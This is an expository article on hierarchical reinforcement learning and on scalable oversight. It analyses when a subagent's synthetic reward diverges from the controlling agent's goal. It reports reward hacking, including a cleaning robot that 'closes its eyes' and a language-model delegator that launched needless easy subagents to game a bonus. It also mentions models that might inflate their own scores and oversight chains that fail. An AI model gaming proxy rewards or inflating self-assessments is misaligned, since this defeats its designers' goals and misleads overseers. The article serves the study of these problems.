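# Subagents whose goals diverge from the controlling agent's objective in hierarchical learning systems

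## How a hierarchical learning system divides its work

Hierarchical reinforcement learning trains software agents on long tasks. A controlling agent splits the task into subgoals and assigns them to subagents, which learn to achieve them. The controlling agent learns from the top-level goal, the result the whole system is meant to produce. A subagent usually learns from a narrower reward that the system generates when the subgoal is complete, so it may collect its own reward in a way that makes the whole task go worse. AI safety researchers raised that possibility in 2016, and it now also applies to language models that hand parts of a task to other model instances.

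### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates accidents in machine learning with a fictional office-cleaning robot, which can also illustrate the basics of reinforcement learning. The robot's state at any moment includes its position, the condition of the floor and the amount of water in its tank. The robot takes an action, such as turning a wheel or lowering the mop, which leads to a new state and a number called the reward. The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

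The sum usually counts early rewards for more than late ones. If R₁ is the reward after the next step, R₂ the one after that, and so on, the agent maximises the expected size of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its face value, and a reward a thousand steps away for practically nothing. The value of a state is the G that the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy. Values matter because they let an agent learn before a task is over. If standing beside a spill with a wet mop has a high value, then fetching the mop was a good move, even though it earned no reward at the time. Many algorithms learn values by correcting a guess after every step, moving it towards the reward just received plus γ times the guess for the next state. News of a reward therefore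 creeps backwards from the place where the agent earned it, often a single step per pass.

How hard it is to learn from reward depends a great deal on how often the reward arrives. A dense reward comes often enough for the agent to tell a good action from a bad one soon afterwards. For example, a cleaning robot might get a point for each clean patch of floor. A sparse reward is zero at nearly every step. The robot might get only a single rating from the office manager the next morning, by which time it may have made fifty thousand movements. The manager's rating is much closer to what people want from a cleaning robot, but it is very hard to learn from, and an agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from.

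The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* was for years the standard example, because the player must climb down several ladders and cross a room to pick up a key before scoring anything. Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, noted that the basic deep-learning agent of the day scored zero and the best system averaged 4.16 points, though the key alone is worth 100.

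### One full training cycle

Their remedy was a two-level system that shows the division of work about as clearly as any. Besides the controlling agent and the subagent, it has an internal critic, which checks whether the subgoal has been reached and issues the synthetic reward that trains the subagent. A cycle runs as follows, with the cleaning robot in place of the game character.

1. The controlling agent receives the state (coffee on the floor by the printer, a full bin in the kitchen) and picks a subgoal: no more coffee by the printer. Mostly it picks the subgoal with the highest estimated value, and now and then a random one, so that it keeps learning about the alternatives.
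2. The subagent receives the state and the subgoal. It drives, lowers the mop and scrubs, one action at a time, until the coffee is gone or the shift ends.
3. After each action the critic issues a synthetic reward, say 1 if the coffee is gone and 0 if not. The system stores the step in the subagent's memory as a state, a subgoal, an action, a synthetic reward and a next state. Updates to the subagent draw on random batches from this memory and push its sub-policy towards actions that bring in more synthetic reward.
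4. Meanwhile the system adds up whatever top-level reward arrives. When the subagent stops, a single entry goes into a separate memory for the controlling agent: the state in which it chose, the subgoal, the total top-level reward since then, and the state at the end. The controlling agent learns from these entries, and picks again.

So the two levels learn at different speeds and from different numbers. Suppose the subagent needs three hundred steps and knocks over a plant on its way to the printer. Its memory gains three hundred entries, the last of them with a reward of 1. The fallen plant may be visible in the stored states, but no synthetic reward is lower because of it. If the manager's rating drops, the drop reaches the controlling agent as one entry about the decision to go after the coffee. From that entry the controlling agent can learn to choose the subgoal less often. It has no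 way of teaching the subagent to steer round plants, unless somebody gives it a subgoal that includes them. (Some designers keep the top-level reward away from subagents on purpose, a rule known as reward hiding.)

Kulkarni and colleagues first tested the scheme on a toy problem with six states in a row. The agent starts in the second state. Moving left always works, but an attempt to move right sends the agent left half the time. The episode ends at the first state, with a reward of 1 if the agent has visited the sixth state and 0.01 if it has not. Ordinary learning without subgoals ended up with the 0.01 reward. The two-level system, which could pick any state as a subgoal, averaged about 0.13. No policy could average much above 0.2, because even an agent that always tries to move right reaches the sixth state only one time in five.

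For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the subgoals were objects on the screen that a custom-built detector picked out, and the critic checked whether the character had reached the chosen one. For about the first 2.3 million steps, the controlling agent chose subgoals at random, so the subagent was learning to reach ladders and doors before the system had learned which were worth reaching. After about two million more steps of joint training, the system regularly fetched the key and opened a door, scoring around 400 points an episode. The layout is still used, though this result is small by present standards.

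### Options, and choices that last many steps

What exactly does a controlling agent choose between? The standard answer comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, who defined an option. An option has three parts:

- a sub-policy, which picks the actions while the option is running;
- a starting condition, the set of states in which the option is available;
- a stopping condition, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

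One of their examples is an option for opening a door. Its sub-policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. The option is available only where there is a door, and it stops when the door is open. An option for the robot to mop up a spill might start wherever a spill is in view and stop when the floor is dry or the tank is empty. A single ordinary action also counts as an option that always lasts one step, so a controlling agent can choose between long and short options at the same decision point.

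This definition does not specify where the sub-policy comes from. A programmer can write it by hand, or the system can copy it from demonstrations. If the system learns it by reinforcement, the option needs its own reward. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, treats this reward as internal to the agent and separate from the reward that comes from the environment. Its names in the literature include "option reward", "pseudo-reward" and "subgoal reward", all of which are synthetic rewards in the sense used above. In the paper's example, a robot learns to grasp by receiving a positive reward whenever it is holding the object. The higher level separately learns when grasping is useful.

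Choosing among options differs from choosing single actions because an option may run for three steps or three hundred before the controlling agent can choose again. The usual formal model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, and every action takes one time step. Sutton and colleagues proved that any such process, together with any fixed set of options, forms a *semi*-Markov decision process, the variant in which actions take varying amounts of time. This holds because an option's sub-policy and stopping condition determine the probabilities of where it will end, how long it will take and how much reward it will collect, which is all a semi-Markov process requires.

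The practical benefit is that familiar learning rules carry over almost unchanged. Write Q(s, o) for the estimated value of choosing option o in state s. When the option stops after k steps in a new state s′, having gathered a discounted total reward r, the update is

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

where α sets the size of the correction and the maximum runs over the options o′ available in s′. The only novelty is the power k on the discount factor. The rule treats the option as a sealed unit: r, k and s′ go into the update, and the individual actions do not. It also assumes that the options hold still, which they do not while subagents are learning.

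Sutton and colleagues showed how options speed up planning on a grid of four rooms connected by hallways. When the agent planned with single moves, correct values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round of calculation. With options for walking to a hallway, they spread one room per round, and when the goal was in a hallway, the agent had a complete and optimal policy after two rounds. When the experimenters moved the goal to the middle of a room, the agent needed single moves as well, because the hallway options all end in hallways. A hierarchy can therefore fall short of the best result even when every subagent does its job perfectly, because the controlling agent may not have the option it needs.

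### What hierarchy is for

The main argument for accepting that risk is speed. Klissarov and colleagues point to exploration, since an agent that commits to "go to the kitchen" sees more of the building than one that moves at random. They also point to credit assignment, because it is easier to work out which of ten subgoals caused a failure than which of fifty thousand movements did. Skills also transfer, so a robot that can open doors in one office does not have to learn it again in the next. The agent loses some flexibility, though. If a door sticks, for example, it may need an unusual push and jiggle that the ready-made skill does not contain. And if nobody supplies a good way of dividing the task, finding one can take more experience and computation than solving the task directly with a "flat" agent, one without levels.

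It was long unclear how these gains held up at scale, because hierarchical systems were too slow to train for more than some millions of steps, while flat agents trained for billions. Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, closed most of this speed gap. Their system runs at 43,000 steps a second, compared with 50,000 for a similar flat agent and between 55 and 1,200 for four earlier hierarchical methods. They trained it for 30 billion steps on NetHack, a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects in which a good run lasts tens of thousands of steps. Training took about two weeks, and the fastest of the earlier methods would have needed more than nine months.

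The NetHack agent has two subagents. One earns synthetic reward for gains in score and the other for gains in health, while the controlling agent earns the game score. By the end of training, this agent performed well above a flat agent rewarded only for score, and it was still improving. A flat agent rewarded for a weighted mix of score and health did no better than the flat agent rewarded only for score, and neither did a hierarchical agent rewarded only for score at both levels. The improvement on this task therefore required both the hierarchy and the separate rewards.

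The health subagent scores lower than its partner, but the system performs better with it than without it. The controlling agent uses it more when health is low, and almost always at the start of the game, when the character is weak. A synthetic reward that differs from the top-level reward is therefore not a defect in itself, provided that something above the subagent decides when to use that subagent.

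Hierarchy is not always the better choice. In the same work, flat agents with enough training solved all the standard versions of a maze task. The hierarchical system did better only in a G-shaped maze that Henaff and colleagues designed to be misleading, where it succeeded about 70% of the time and the flat agents never did. In most of the experiments, people also wrote the subagents' rewards by hand. A variant that learned all but one of these rewards took longer but eventually did about as well on two small tasks.

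A synthetic reward, whether written by a person or a machine, is nearly always a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers want. "No visible dirt on the floor" is a proxy for a clean office that is easy to check thousands of times a day and right most of the time. Reward hacking is exploiting the gap between the proxy and what the designers want, so that the agent scores well but defeats the purpose of the reward. For example, if the cleaning robot described by Amodei and colleagues is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes.

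## The 2016 argument that hierarchy can stretch human oversight

A robot that closes its eyes would not fool someone who inspected the office for an afternoon, but training takes thousands of practice runs, and nobody can inspect each one for that long. Amodei and colleagues use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of getting good behaviour from a system when people can apply the standard they care about only occasionally. Their example of such a standard is how happy the user would be after examining the result in detail for a few hours.

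Most of the discussion of oversight in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deals with agents that see their reward only some of the time and have to find more readily available signals that predict it. Hierarchical reinforcement learning comes up near the end, in a few short paragraphs and a footnote. The paper calls it particularly promising, but all the oversight experiments it proposes are about agents that see only some of their rewards.

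### The argument and the premise it depends on

Their reasoning has four premises:

1. People can evaluate thoroughly only a small share of what a system does in training.
2. A controlling agent makes few decisions, each of them abstract and long-lasting, and does not have to learn how to carry them out. It may therefore be able to learn from very sparse reward.
3. Subagents receive dense reward however sparse the top-level reward is, because the level above them supplies it.
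4. This synthetic reward represents "correct completion" of whatever the controlling agent asked for.

If all four hold, a small amount of human judgement is enough to train a large system. Amodei and colleagues wrote more cautiously that a successful approach to hierarchical learning "might naturally facilitate scalable oversight".

Suppose the cleaning robot makes fifty thousand movements a night for a thousand nights and gets one careful rating each morning. A flat agent has to spread those thousand ratings over fifty million movements, while a controlling agent that picks ten subgoals a night has to spread them over only ten thousand decisions. But the subagents still have to learn the fifty million movements from synthetic reward, and human judgement affects them only through the choice of subgoals.

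So the argument depends on the premise about correct completion, the only one that connects fast learning to anything the human would approve of. The premises about sparse and dense reward concern how fast agents learn, and the results on *Montezuma's Revenge* and NetHack give them some support. But they would be just as true if the synthetic reward were worthless, because a subagent with a dense reward for the wrong thing quickly learns to do it.

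If "correct" means only that the coffee is gone, a sensor can check it, but a run that knocked over the plant will also pass. If it means that the inspecting human would have liked how the robot did the job, the synthetic reward must already contain the thorough judgement that was scarce to begin with.

The best reply is probably that small jobs are easier to judge than large ones. A designer might be able to build a decent check for whether a spill is gone, but not for whether an office is in good order. Hierarchy would then reduce the human oversight needed wherever doing the pieces well produces a good whole. How often that happens surely varies from task to task, and Amodei and colleagues offer no evidence on it.

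### The doubt in the footnote

They raise this doubt themselves in a footnote to their conclusion, which warns that subagents may take actions that do not serve the top-level agent's real goals, "in the same way" that a human may worry about the top-level agent. They call the analogy intriguing and suggest that research on each problem might help with the other. They give no example or mechanism, but the worry bears directly on the premise about correct completion. If the synthetic reward captured everything that mattered about a subgoal, a subagent that had learned it well would have little room to work against the level above.

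The core of the analogy is sound. A person who wants a clean office gives the robot a rating, and a controlling agent whose plan requires a dry floor gives a subagent a point when a sensor reads "dry". Both reward a proxy for what they want, so a delegate could become very good at earning the reward without achieving the goal.

Both also lack the ways people convey their reasons when they delegate to each other. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account, describes how a manager's plans and values reach a subordinate through professional training, unspoken habits and conversation. A manager can ask "do you see why this matters" and get an answer. With an AI agent, people have to spell out those reasons beforehand. The two-level system of Kulkarni and colleagues has no input for them, since the subagent receives only the state, a subgoal and a numerical reward.

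The analogy is also weaker because the controlling agent's objective is an explicit number. Researchers can record it beside the subagent's synthetic reward for a million runs and see whether one falls as the other rises. They cannot do this with human aims, which nobody has written down. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, treat this as a basic obstacle because users have only an implicit understanding of what they want from a task.

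The controlling agent is also an imperfect learner. In the system of Kulkarni and colleagues, it began by picking subgoals at random. People choose bad means too, but they do not usually start by giving random orders. It is hard to say whether the controlling agent's "real goals" at that stage were the top-level reward or the values it had learned so far, which were mostly wrong. If a subagent flawlessly mops a room that was already clean, the fault lies with the level above it.

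In a hierarchy, the top-level reward can differ from what people want, and the subagents' goals can differ from the controlling agent's objective. Correcting the second mismatch aligns the subagents with the top-level reward, but that reward may still be a poor proxy for what people want.

Richard Mallah took up the footnote in the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), a long catalogue of research topics for a conference that January. He called the hierarchical set-up "somewhat of a microcosm of AI safety overall", because subagents can do things that do not serve the goals of the agent above. The catalogue cites the paper by Amodei and colleagues and Jan Leike's 2016 thesis on general reinforcement learning, but adds no argument of its own. Another entry notes "extremely little research" on how one algorithm can control another that may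 be optimising something else. "Microcosm" is a fair word in that researchers can measure the divergence between agents' goals in a small setting, but fixing it there would not necessarily fix it between people and machines.

### Human feedback at two levels

In 2024, Yan and Lipton analysed the oversight argument mathematically in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that people can reliably judge an output only up to a certain length. In their running example, a controlling agent chooses the arguments for an essay, and subagents write them out. With 20 arguments of 200 words each, the essay has 4,000 words, but a labeller can judge at most 200 words at a time.

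Yan and Lipton assume a goal function that turns each of the controlling agent's choices into a target. If the agent chooses "add an argument using X", the target is the essay so far with that argument included. They also assume that some sub-policy can always reach the target.

The subagent's reward is the human's rating of each step, between 0 and 1, plus a large bonus κ at the last step if it has reached the target. The bonus is at least 2 × H_h × H_l, where H_h is the number of subtasks and H_l is the number of steps in each. This is twice the most that the whole output could earn in ratings. For the essay, the bonus is at least 8,000 points, while the ratings in any one subtask can total at most 200, so a subagent can never gain by giving up the target for better ratings.

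The bonus is so large because a subagent can do well on its subtask and still leave a bad state for everything that follows. For example, it may write an elegant paragraph that the rest of the essay can't build on. Ideally the subagent's reward would include the value of the state it leaves behind, but nobody can calculate that value while the other policies are still learning, so the bonus rewards reaching the target instead. The bonus also lets the controlling agent plan as if each subgoal will succeed, without having to keep re-estimating what its changing subagents will do.

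Yan and Lipton measure success by regret, the total return that the system loses during learning compared with the best hierarchical policy that always reaches its targets. They prove that the system's regret is at most the sum of the subtasks' regrets plus a term that grows with the square root of the number of visits to the subtasks. With a standard learning algorithm inside each subtask, and without anyone scoring a whole essay, total regret over K essays grows roughly as √K. The average loss per essay therefore shrinks towards zero, and the bound on it falls to about a tenth with a hundred times as many essays.

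That result needs numerical scores, but labellers can often say only which of two outputs is better. Feedback on the pieces may then not be enough. Yan and Lipton show that for any deterministic way of learning the top-level choices from such comparisons, there is a task on which the regret does not shrink, however many comparisons of pieces people supply. For example, comparing two write-ups of the same argument shows which is better written but not whether the essay should have used a different argument, so someone may have to compare outlines as well.

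The labeller can judge an outline by how well the subagents would write it up today, or by how good it would be if they did so perfectly. Judging by present performance takes more effort, because the labeller must keep track of what the subagents can do, but it makes better use of the data. Halving the part of the error that comes from comparisons of pieces takes about four times as many comparisons if labellers judge by present performance, and about sixteen times as many if they imagine perfect execution. In some tasks, comparisons of pieces already cover everything that matters for choosing between outlines. It is then better to skip feedback on outlines, since it only slows learning.

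This supports a rather different claim from the one made in 2016. In the original argument, people occasionally judge the whole result, and a machine-made reward trains the subagents. In Yan and Lipton's version with numerical scores, a person rates every piece of every output. Hierarchy makes each piece smaller but doesn't reduce the total amount a person has to judge, so it helps when essays are too long to assess but not when there are too few readers. The proof also assumes correct completion. Yan and Lipton say the learned policy is "only as good as the goal function" that someone chooses. They suggest trying several candidate goal functions and keeping the best, which works if the candidates include a good one.

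### Delegating the evaluation

If the reward is the weak point, one remedy is to have machines help people judge, as in recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018. It builds on ordinary reward modelling, in which a user gives feedback on an agent's behaviour, a model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains on the predictions. In the recursive version, the user trains a simple agent this way and then uses it to help evaluate a more capable one. Each agent then helps the user evaluate the next.

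Suppose an agent is learning to write a fantasy novel. The user cannot read every draft, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. These jobs are easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so the user can train the assistants with ordinary feedback.

In a hierarchical system, the lower agents would write the chapters, whereas here the assistants report on them. A careless chapter-writer produces a bad chapter, but a careless assistant produces a wrong rating, which then trains the novelist in the wrong direction. Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it. If so, delegating the evaluation is safer than delegating the work. They also suggest combining the two approaches by giving the reward model levels that match the agent's, so that feedback on spelling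 and tone trains the lower level and feedback on plot trains the upper one.

Leike and colleagues name two remaining difficulties. One is that the user has to divide up the evaluation without leaving anything out. If no assistant checks whether the ending follows from the story, the novelist can write endings that don't. One agent could propose the division and another could look for omissions, though that second agent might have blind spots too. The other difficulty is that mistakes by early assistants may grow as they pass up the chain. Yan and Lipton's result is encouraging because losses in the subtasks add rather than multiply. But their proof assumes accurate human ratings of each piece, so it does not cover a chain in which the raters are trained agents.

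Later work has not resolved this. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, using four games that include debate and planting hidden flaws in code. They then worked out in theory when a chain of overseers succeeds if each trusted model vets a stronger one, which becomes the next overseer. The chance of success depends on the abilities of the overseer and the model it vets at each step, and is highest at a particular number of steps.

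Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which discusses AI agents that do safety research. They argue that recursive reward modelling may fail because it has no good way to combine evidence from assistants whose errors are correlated. If ten assistants each have a 10% chance of missing a flaw and err independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion, but if they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, the chance may stay close to 10%. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it applies to any scheme in which the assistants share their training.

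### Tests with language models

The most direct evidence on the 2016 argument comes from language models that launch copies of themselves as subagents to handle parts of a task. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on a game in which players craft items from recipes. They trained one version by rewarding each subagent for its own subtask and another by giving every subagent a copy of the top-level reward. After 100 training steps, the first version solved 89% of test tasks and the second solved 79%.

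This is good evidence for dense reward in a setting where a program could check every crafted item exactly. Gandhi and colleagues note that credit goes to the right place only to the extent that the success signal matches real success in the subtask. They also tried giving the delegating copy a bonus for each subagent that succeeded. The delegator gamed this reward by launching many subagents on easy, needless subtasks, and success on the real task collapsed after about 40 steps. Basing the bonus on the share of subagents that succeeded, rather than the number, avoided the problem.

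In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), Lyu, Li and colleagues varied the quality of the subagents' reward. The copy of the model that delegates a subtask writes a list of weighted success criteria before the subagent starts, and another copy later scores the work against the list. To improve the criteria, they ran the same subtask several times, had an outside judge mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and rewarded criteria that scored the successes higher. They did not use the top-level reward to improve the criteria because the same model writes them and does the work, so it might have learned to inflate its own scores.

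One of the two test beds was a text game in which agents share a world and interfere with each other. No program can check the subtasks there, so a larger language model served as the outside judge.

| Source of the subagents' reward | Calls to the outside judge in training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Outside judge marks every subtask (the method of Gandhi and colleagues) | 147,800 | 51.9% |
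| Model's own criteria, untrained | 0 | 51.1% |
| Model's own criteria, trained against the judge | 43,700 | 60.3% |
| The same, plus a reward for useful delegation | 35,790 | 65.1% |

The systems in the middle two rows have the same hierarchy and the same kind of dense reward, but only one uses a model that has learned to write criteria that track real success. That difference accounted for nine percentage points.

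Learning to judge work may also have made the model better at doing it, and Lyu and colleagues believe this explains part of the gain. But when they trained the criteria without using them to reward the subagents, success on this game fell to 45.6%, so better judgement alone cannot explain all of it. On the crafting game, they also tried adding a reward for criteria that spread the scores widely, whether or not the high scores went to successful attempts. The scores stopped tracking success, which lowered the success rate from 74.8% to 65.8%, below the 72.3% that the model achieved with untrained criteria.

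The table also comes closer than anything else here to testing the 2016 argument's conclusion, since the best system solved more tasks than the first with about a quarter as many outside judgements. But both games are synthetic, and the model has only four billion parameters. The scarce resource in the original argument was careful human evaluation. Neither game used any, and a program always checked the final result.

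## What counts as divergence between a subagent and its controlling agent

Amodei and colleagues warned about subagents whose actions do not serve the goals of the level above, but they offered no test for this divergence. A test would help distinguish it from more ordinary failures in a hierarchy. If a cleaning robot leaves coffee on the floor, its motor may be weak or its instructions may be poor, and changing its reward would fix neither problem.

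### Two scores for one sub-policy

Write π for the controlling agent's policy and σ for the sub-policy. Running them together yields two scores: J_top(π, σ), the expected total of top-level reward, and J_sub(π, σ), the expected total of synthetic reward. Each score depends on both policies, because the controlling agent decides when the subagent runs and what happens after it stops. The pair is divergent if the subagent could switch to some other sub-policy σ′ for which

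J_sub(π, σ′) > J_sub(π, σ) and J_top(π, σ′) < J_top(π, σ).

In other words, the synthetic reward favours a change that makes the overall result worse.

Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a spill elsewhere in the building. The west door is 3 steps away and leaves 10 more steps to the spill. The east door is 5 steps away and leaves 4. The controlling agent's reward is −1 per step until the robot reaches the spill, but the subagent's is −1 per step only until the robot leaves the room. Training therefore pushes the subagent west, and the whole trip takes 13 steps instead of 9. Switching from east to west raises the subagent's return, J_sub, from −5 to −3 and lowers the controlling agent's return, J_top, from −9 to −13, so the pair is divergent. More training would not help, because going west already maximizes the subagent's reward.

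The definition has the same form as the one *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gives for single agents. The paper calls two reward functions "hackable" if some switch between available policies raises the return on one function and lowers the return on the other. It does not discuss hierarchies, but its theorems should carry over as long as the controlling agent's policy stays fixed, because the subagent then faces an ordinary decision process with two reward functions.

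One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the household. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the omission is harmless, because any set of clean rooms that scores higher than another on the proxy is worth at least as much to the household. If the proxy rewards only the attic, there is a conflict, because the attic alone then scores higher than the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth more to the household.

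Even the harmless version can cause harm if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic and kitchen every day, which earns 1 from the proxy and is worth 2 to the household. If it switches to cleaning the attic and bedroom on six days out of ten and nothing on the rest, it averages 1.2 on both measures, which raises the proxy reward but leaves the household worse off. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, when every random policy is available, two reward functions avoid conflict only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that come close to the best proxy score does not remove the conflict.

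Under a strict reading of this definition, almost every synthetic reward diverges from the top-level reward, but many of these conflicts hardly matter. For example, further training on the proxy would lead the robot to clean the attic and bedroom every day, which would leave the household no worse off than at the start. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and suggest counting a conflict only when the loss in true reward exceeds some threshold.

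Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also find the strict version too restrictive, and they compare the outcome of optimisation with a baseline instead. In the formal statement that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives of their definition, the proxy has to correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and hacking means that the best policy by the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. For a subagent this becomes

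J_top(π, σ*) < J_top(π, σ_ref),

where σ* has the highest synthetic return and σ_ref might be the sub-policy in use before training. If the robot used to leave by the east door, training has made things worse. If it used to wander about for 40 steps, going west is a big improvement and the looser definition finds nothing wrong, although the robot still wastes four steps a trip. The strict definition is better for asking what could go wrong, and the looser one for deciding whether to keep a trained subagent.

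### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

The two-door problem is a variant of one that Thomas Dietterich (2000) described in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. In MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into subtasks and gives each one a stopping condition, a list of permitted actions (which may include calling other subtasks) and a pseudo-reward, which specifies how desirable each stopping state is. A MAXQ subagent learns from the pseudo-reward plus any top-level reward that arrives while it is running, so it has more information to learn from than the subagents of Kulkarni and colleagues.

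MAXQ stores the value of a situation in pieces, one for each level. Dietterich's example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid that has to collect a passenger and deliver them. Each action costs 1 and a delivery earns 20. In one situation, the taxi needs 1 move to reach the passenger, 1 action to pick them up, 7 moves to the destination and 1 action to put them down, for a net value of 10. MAXQ computes it as

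−1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10.

The first −1 is the reward for the next move, and the 0 is the reward for the rest of the drive to the passenger. The second −1 is the reward for the pick-up, and the 12 is the total reward for everything after that: 20 for the delivery minus 8 for the remaining actions. The navigating subagent chooses its moves using only the terms from its own subtask, so the 12, which belongs to the top level, doesn't affect its choices.

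This is why Dietterich needed two notions of optimality:

- A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the highest total reward of all policies that fit the given hierarchy.
- In a *recursively optimal* policy, each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, judged by the top-level reward earned during it plus its pseudo-reward, and given the policies of the subtasks below it.

Neither has to be the best possible policy, because the hierarchy itself may exclude that. MAXQ's learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy.

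In Dietterich's example, a robot in the left-hand of two rooms must reach a goal in the right-hand room through an upper or a lower door. Each move gives a reward of -1. One subtask is to leave the left room, with a pseudo-reward of 0 at either door, and the other is to reach the goal. The goal is 2 steps from the upper door and 6 from the lower door. Because both doors have the same pseudo-reward, the robot leaves by the lower door from squares nearer to it, which is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. Always using the upper door fits the hierarchy and does better overall, but it isn't recursively optimal, because from those squares the robot takes a longer route out of the room.

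According to Dietterich, nobody had noticed this problem before because earlier work gave each subtask a single end state, and then it cannot arise.

In *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012) trained a taxi on a six-by-six grid with two waiting passengers, who paid with varying generosity. The recursively optimal learner ended up slightly worse than two hierarchically optimal ones because it was too willing to take generous passengers to remote places. Its subtask of serving a passenger included the fare but not the effect of being stranded far from the next passenger.

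### What it takes to close the gap

In the two-door example, a designer can change the subagent's choice by changing its final reward:

| Final reward at the doors | Score for going west | Score for going east | Door chosen | Steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at both | −3 | −5 | West | 13 |
| −3 at the west door, 0 at the east door | −6 | −5 | East | 9 |
| True remaining cost: −10 west, −4 east | −13 | −9 | East | 9 |

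Any penalty above 2 on the west door works from this square, because the west door is only 2 steps closer. Elsewhere in the room, such a penalty may be too small or too large. From a square 2 steps from the west door and 6 from the east, the trip takes 12 steps by the west door and 10 by the east, but with a penalty of 3 the robot still goes west. With a penalty of 10, a robot 1 step from the west door and 9 from the east goes east and takes 13 steps, when going west would take 11.

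Using the true remaining costs gives the right answer from every square. The top-level return from the start of a subtask is the reward collected during the subtask plus the value, to the controlling agent, of the state in which it ends. If the subagent receives the same rewards along the way and that value at the end, its score equals the top-level return, so no change can raise one and lower the other. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as one of two common settings for the final reward. An option can receive the value at the level above, while a subagent that has to reach a given goal can receive zero.

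Setting the pseudo-reward correctly requires someone to know that the doors are worth −10 and −4. Dietterich writes that this "essentially requires guessing the value function of the optimal policy" wherever the subtask can stop. But delegation was meant to let the subagent learn to leave the room without knowing what lies beyond it. Dean and Lin showed in 1995 that a system can start from guesses, solve the whole problem, correct the guesses and repeat until it reaches a hierarchically optimal policy. This is not always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

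Not knowing what lies beyond the doors also has benefits. A subagent that leaves by the nearest door needs to know only its own position, and the controlling agent can reuse it wherever the goal is. If the value of each door depends on the goal, the subagent must also know the goal and learn a different route for each one. *Policy-contingent abstraction for robust robot control* (2012) notes that researchers generally consider recursive optimality more scalable for this reason. A designer can also compromise by seeking hierarchical optimality where it matters most. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that MAXQ allows this by passing relevant facts, such as the destination, to a subtask as parameters.

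Splitting the subgoal avoids the guessing. One subagent learns to leave by the west door and another by the east, and the controlling agent learns from experience that the trips take 13 and 9 steps, respectively. This adds a skill to train and an option to choose from, and it works only if the door is all that matters about how the robot leaves. Marthi and colleagues point out that this condition fails if a taxi has a fuel gauge, since the route then affects how much fuel remains on arrival. Similarly, a robot told to use the east door can still get there with an empty water tank, or after breaking a plant on the way. They argue that the final reward has to cover whatever the level above cares about *and* the subagent affects. A taxi driver may care about the value of their shares, but the reward can leave that out because the route doesn't affect it.

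### Failures that look like divergence

When a subagent's goal diverges from the controlling agent's, getting better at the subgoal makes the overall result worse. A subagent that is too weak to reach its subgoals is a different case. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes robots whose planner proposes subgoals that suit the task but are beyond the ability of the low-level controller, even though each part has been trained well by itself. The system fails, but the overall result would improve if the low-level controller got better at reaching those subgoals.

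A bad subgoal is harder to distinguish from divergence. Dietterich changes the maze so that the square just before the upper door carries a large penalty L, which makes the lower door the better exit. The programmer still forces the robot through the upper door by setting a pseudo-reward of −10L at the lower one. The robot obeys and incurs the penalty. Both inequalities in the definition hold, because obeying raises the subagent's score and lowers the top-level return.

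It therefore also helps to ask whether the loss would remain if the subagent achieved the subgoal in the way that was best for the top-level goal. Every route through the upper door incurs the penalty, so the loss would remain, and the fault lies with the order. The robot could have followed the order "Leave the room" at no loss by going east, so there the fault lies in how the system rewarded it. The question has a clear answer only where the subgoal exists separately from the reward, for example as a written instruction. If the subagent receives only a number, nothing else shows what the controlling agent wanted, and there is little difference between a bad order and a bad reward.

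A trained subagent may also pursue something other than its reward. Suppose the robot learned in training to head for green exit signs, and someone hangs one over a cupboard. The robot goes to the cupboard and never leaves the room, so its own reward falls along with the top-level return. A perfect synthetic reward would not have prevented this if every door in training had such a sign.

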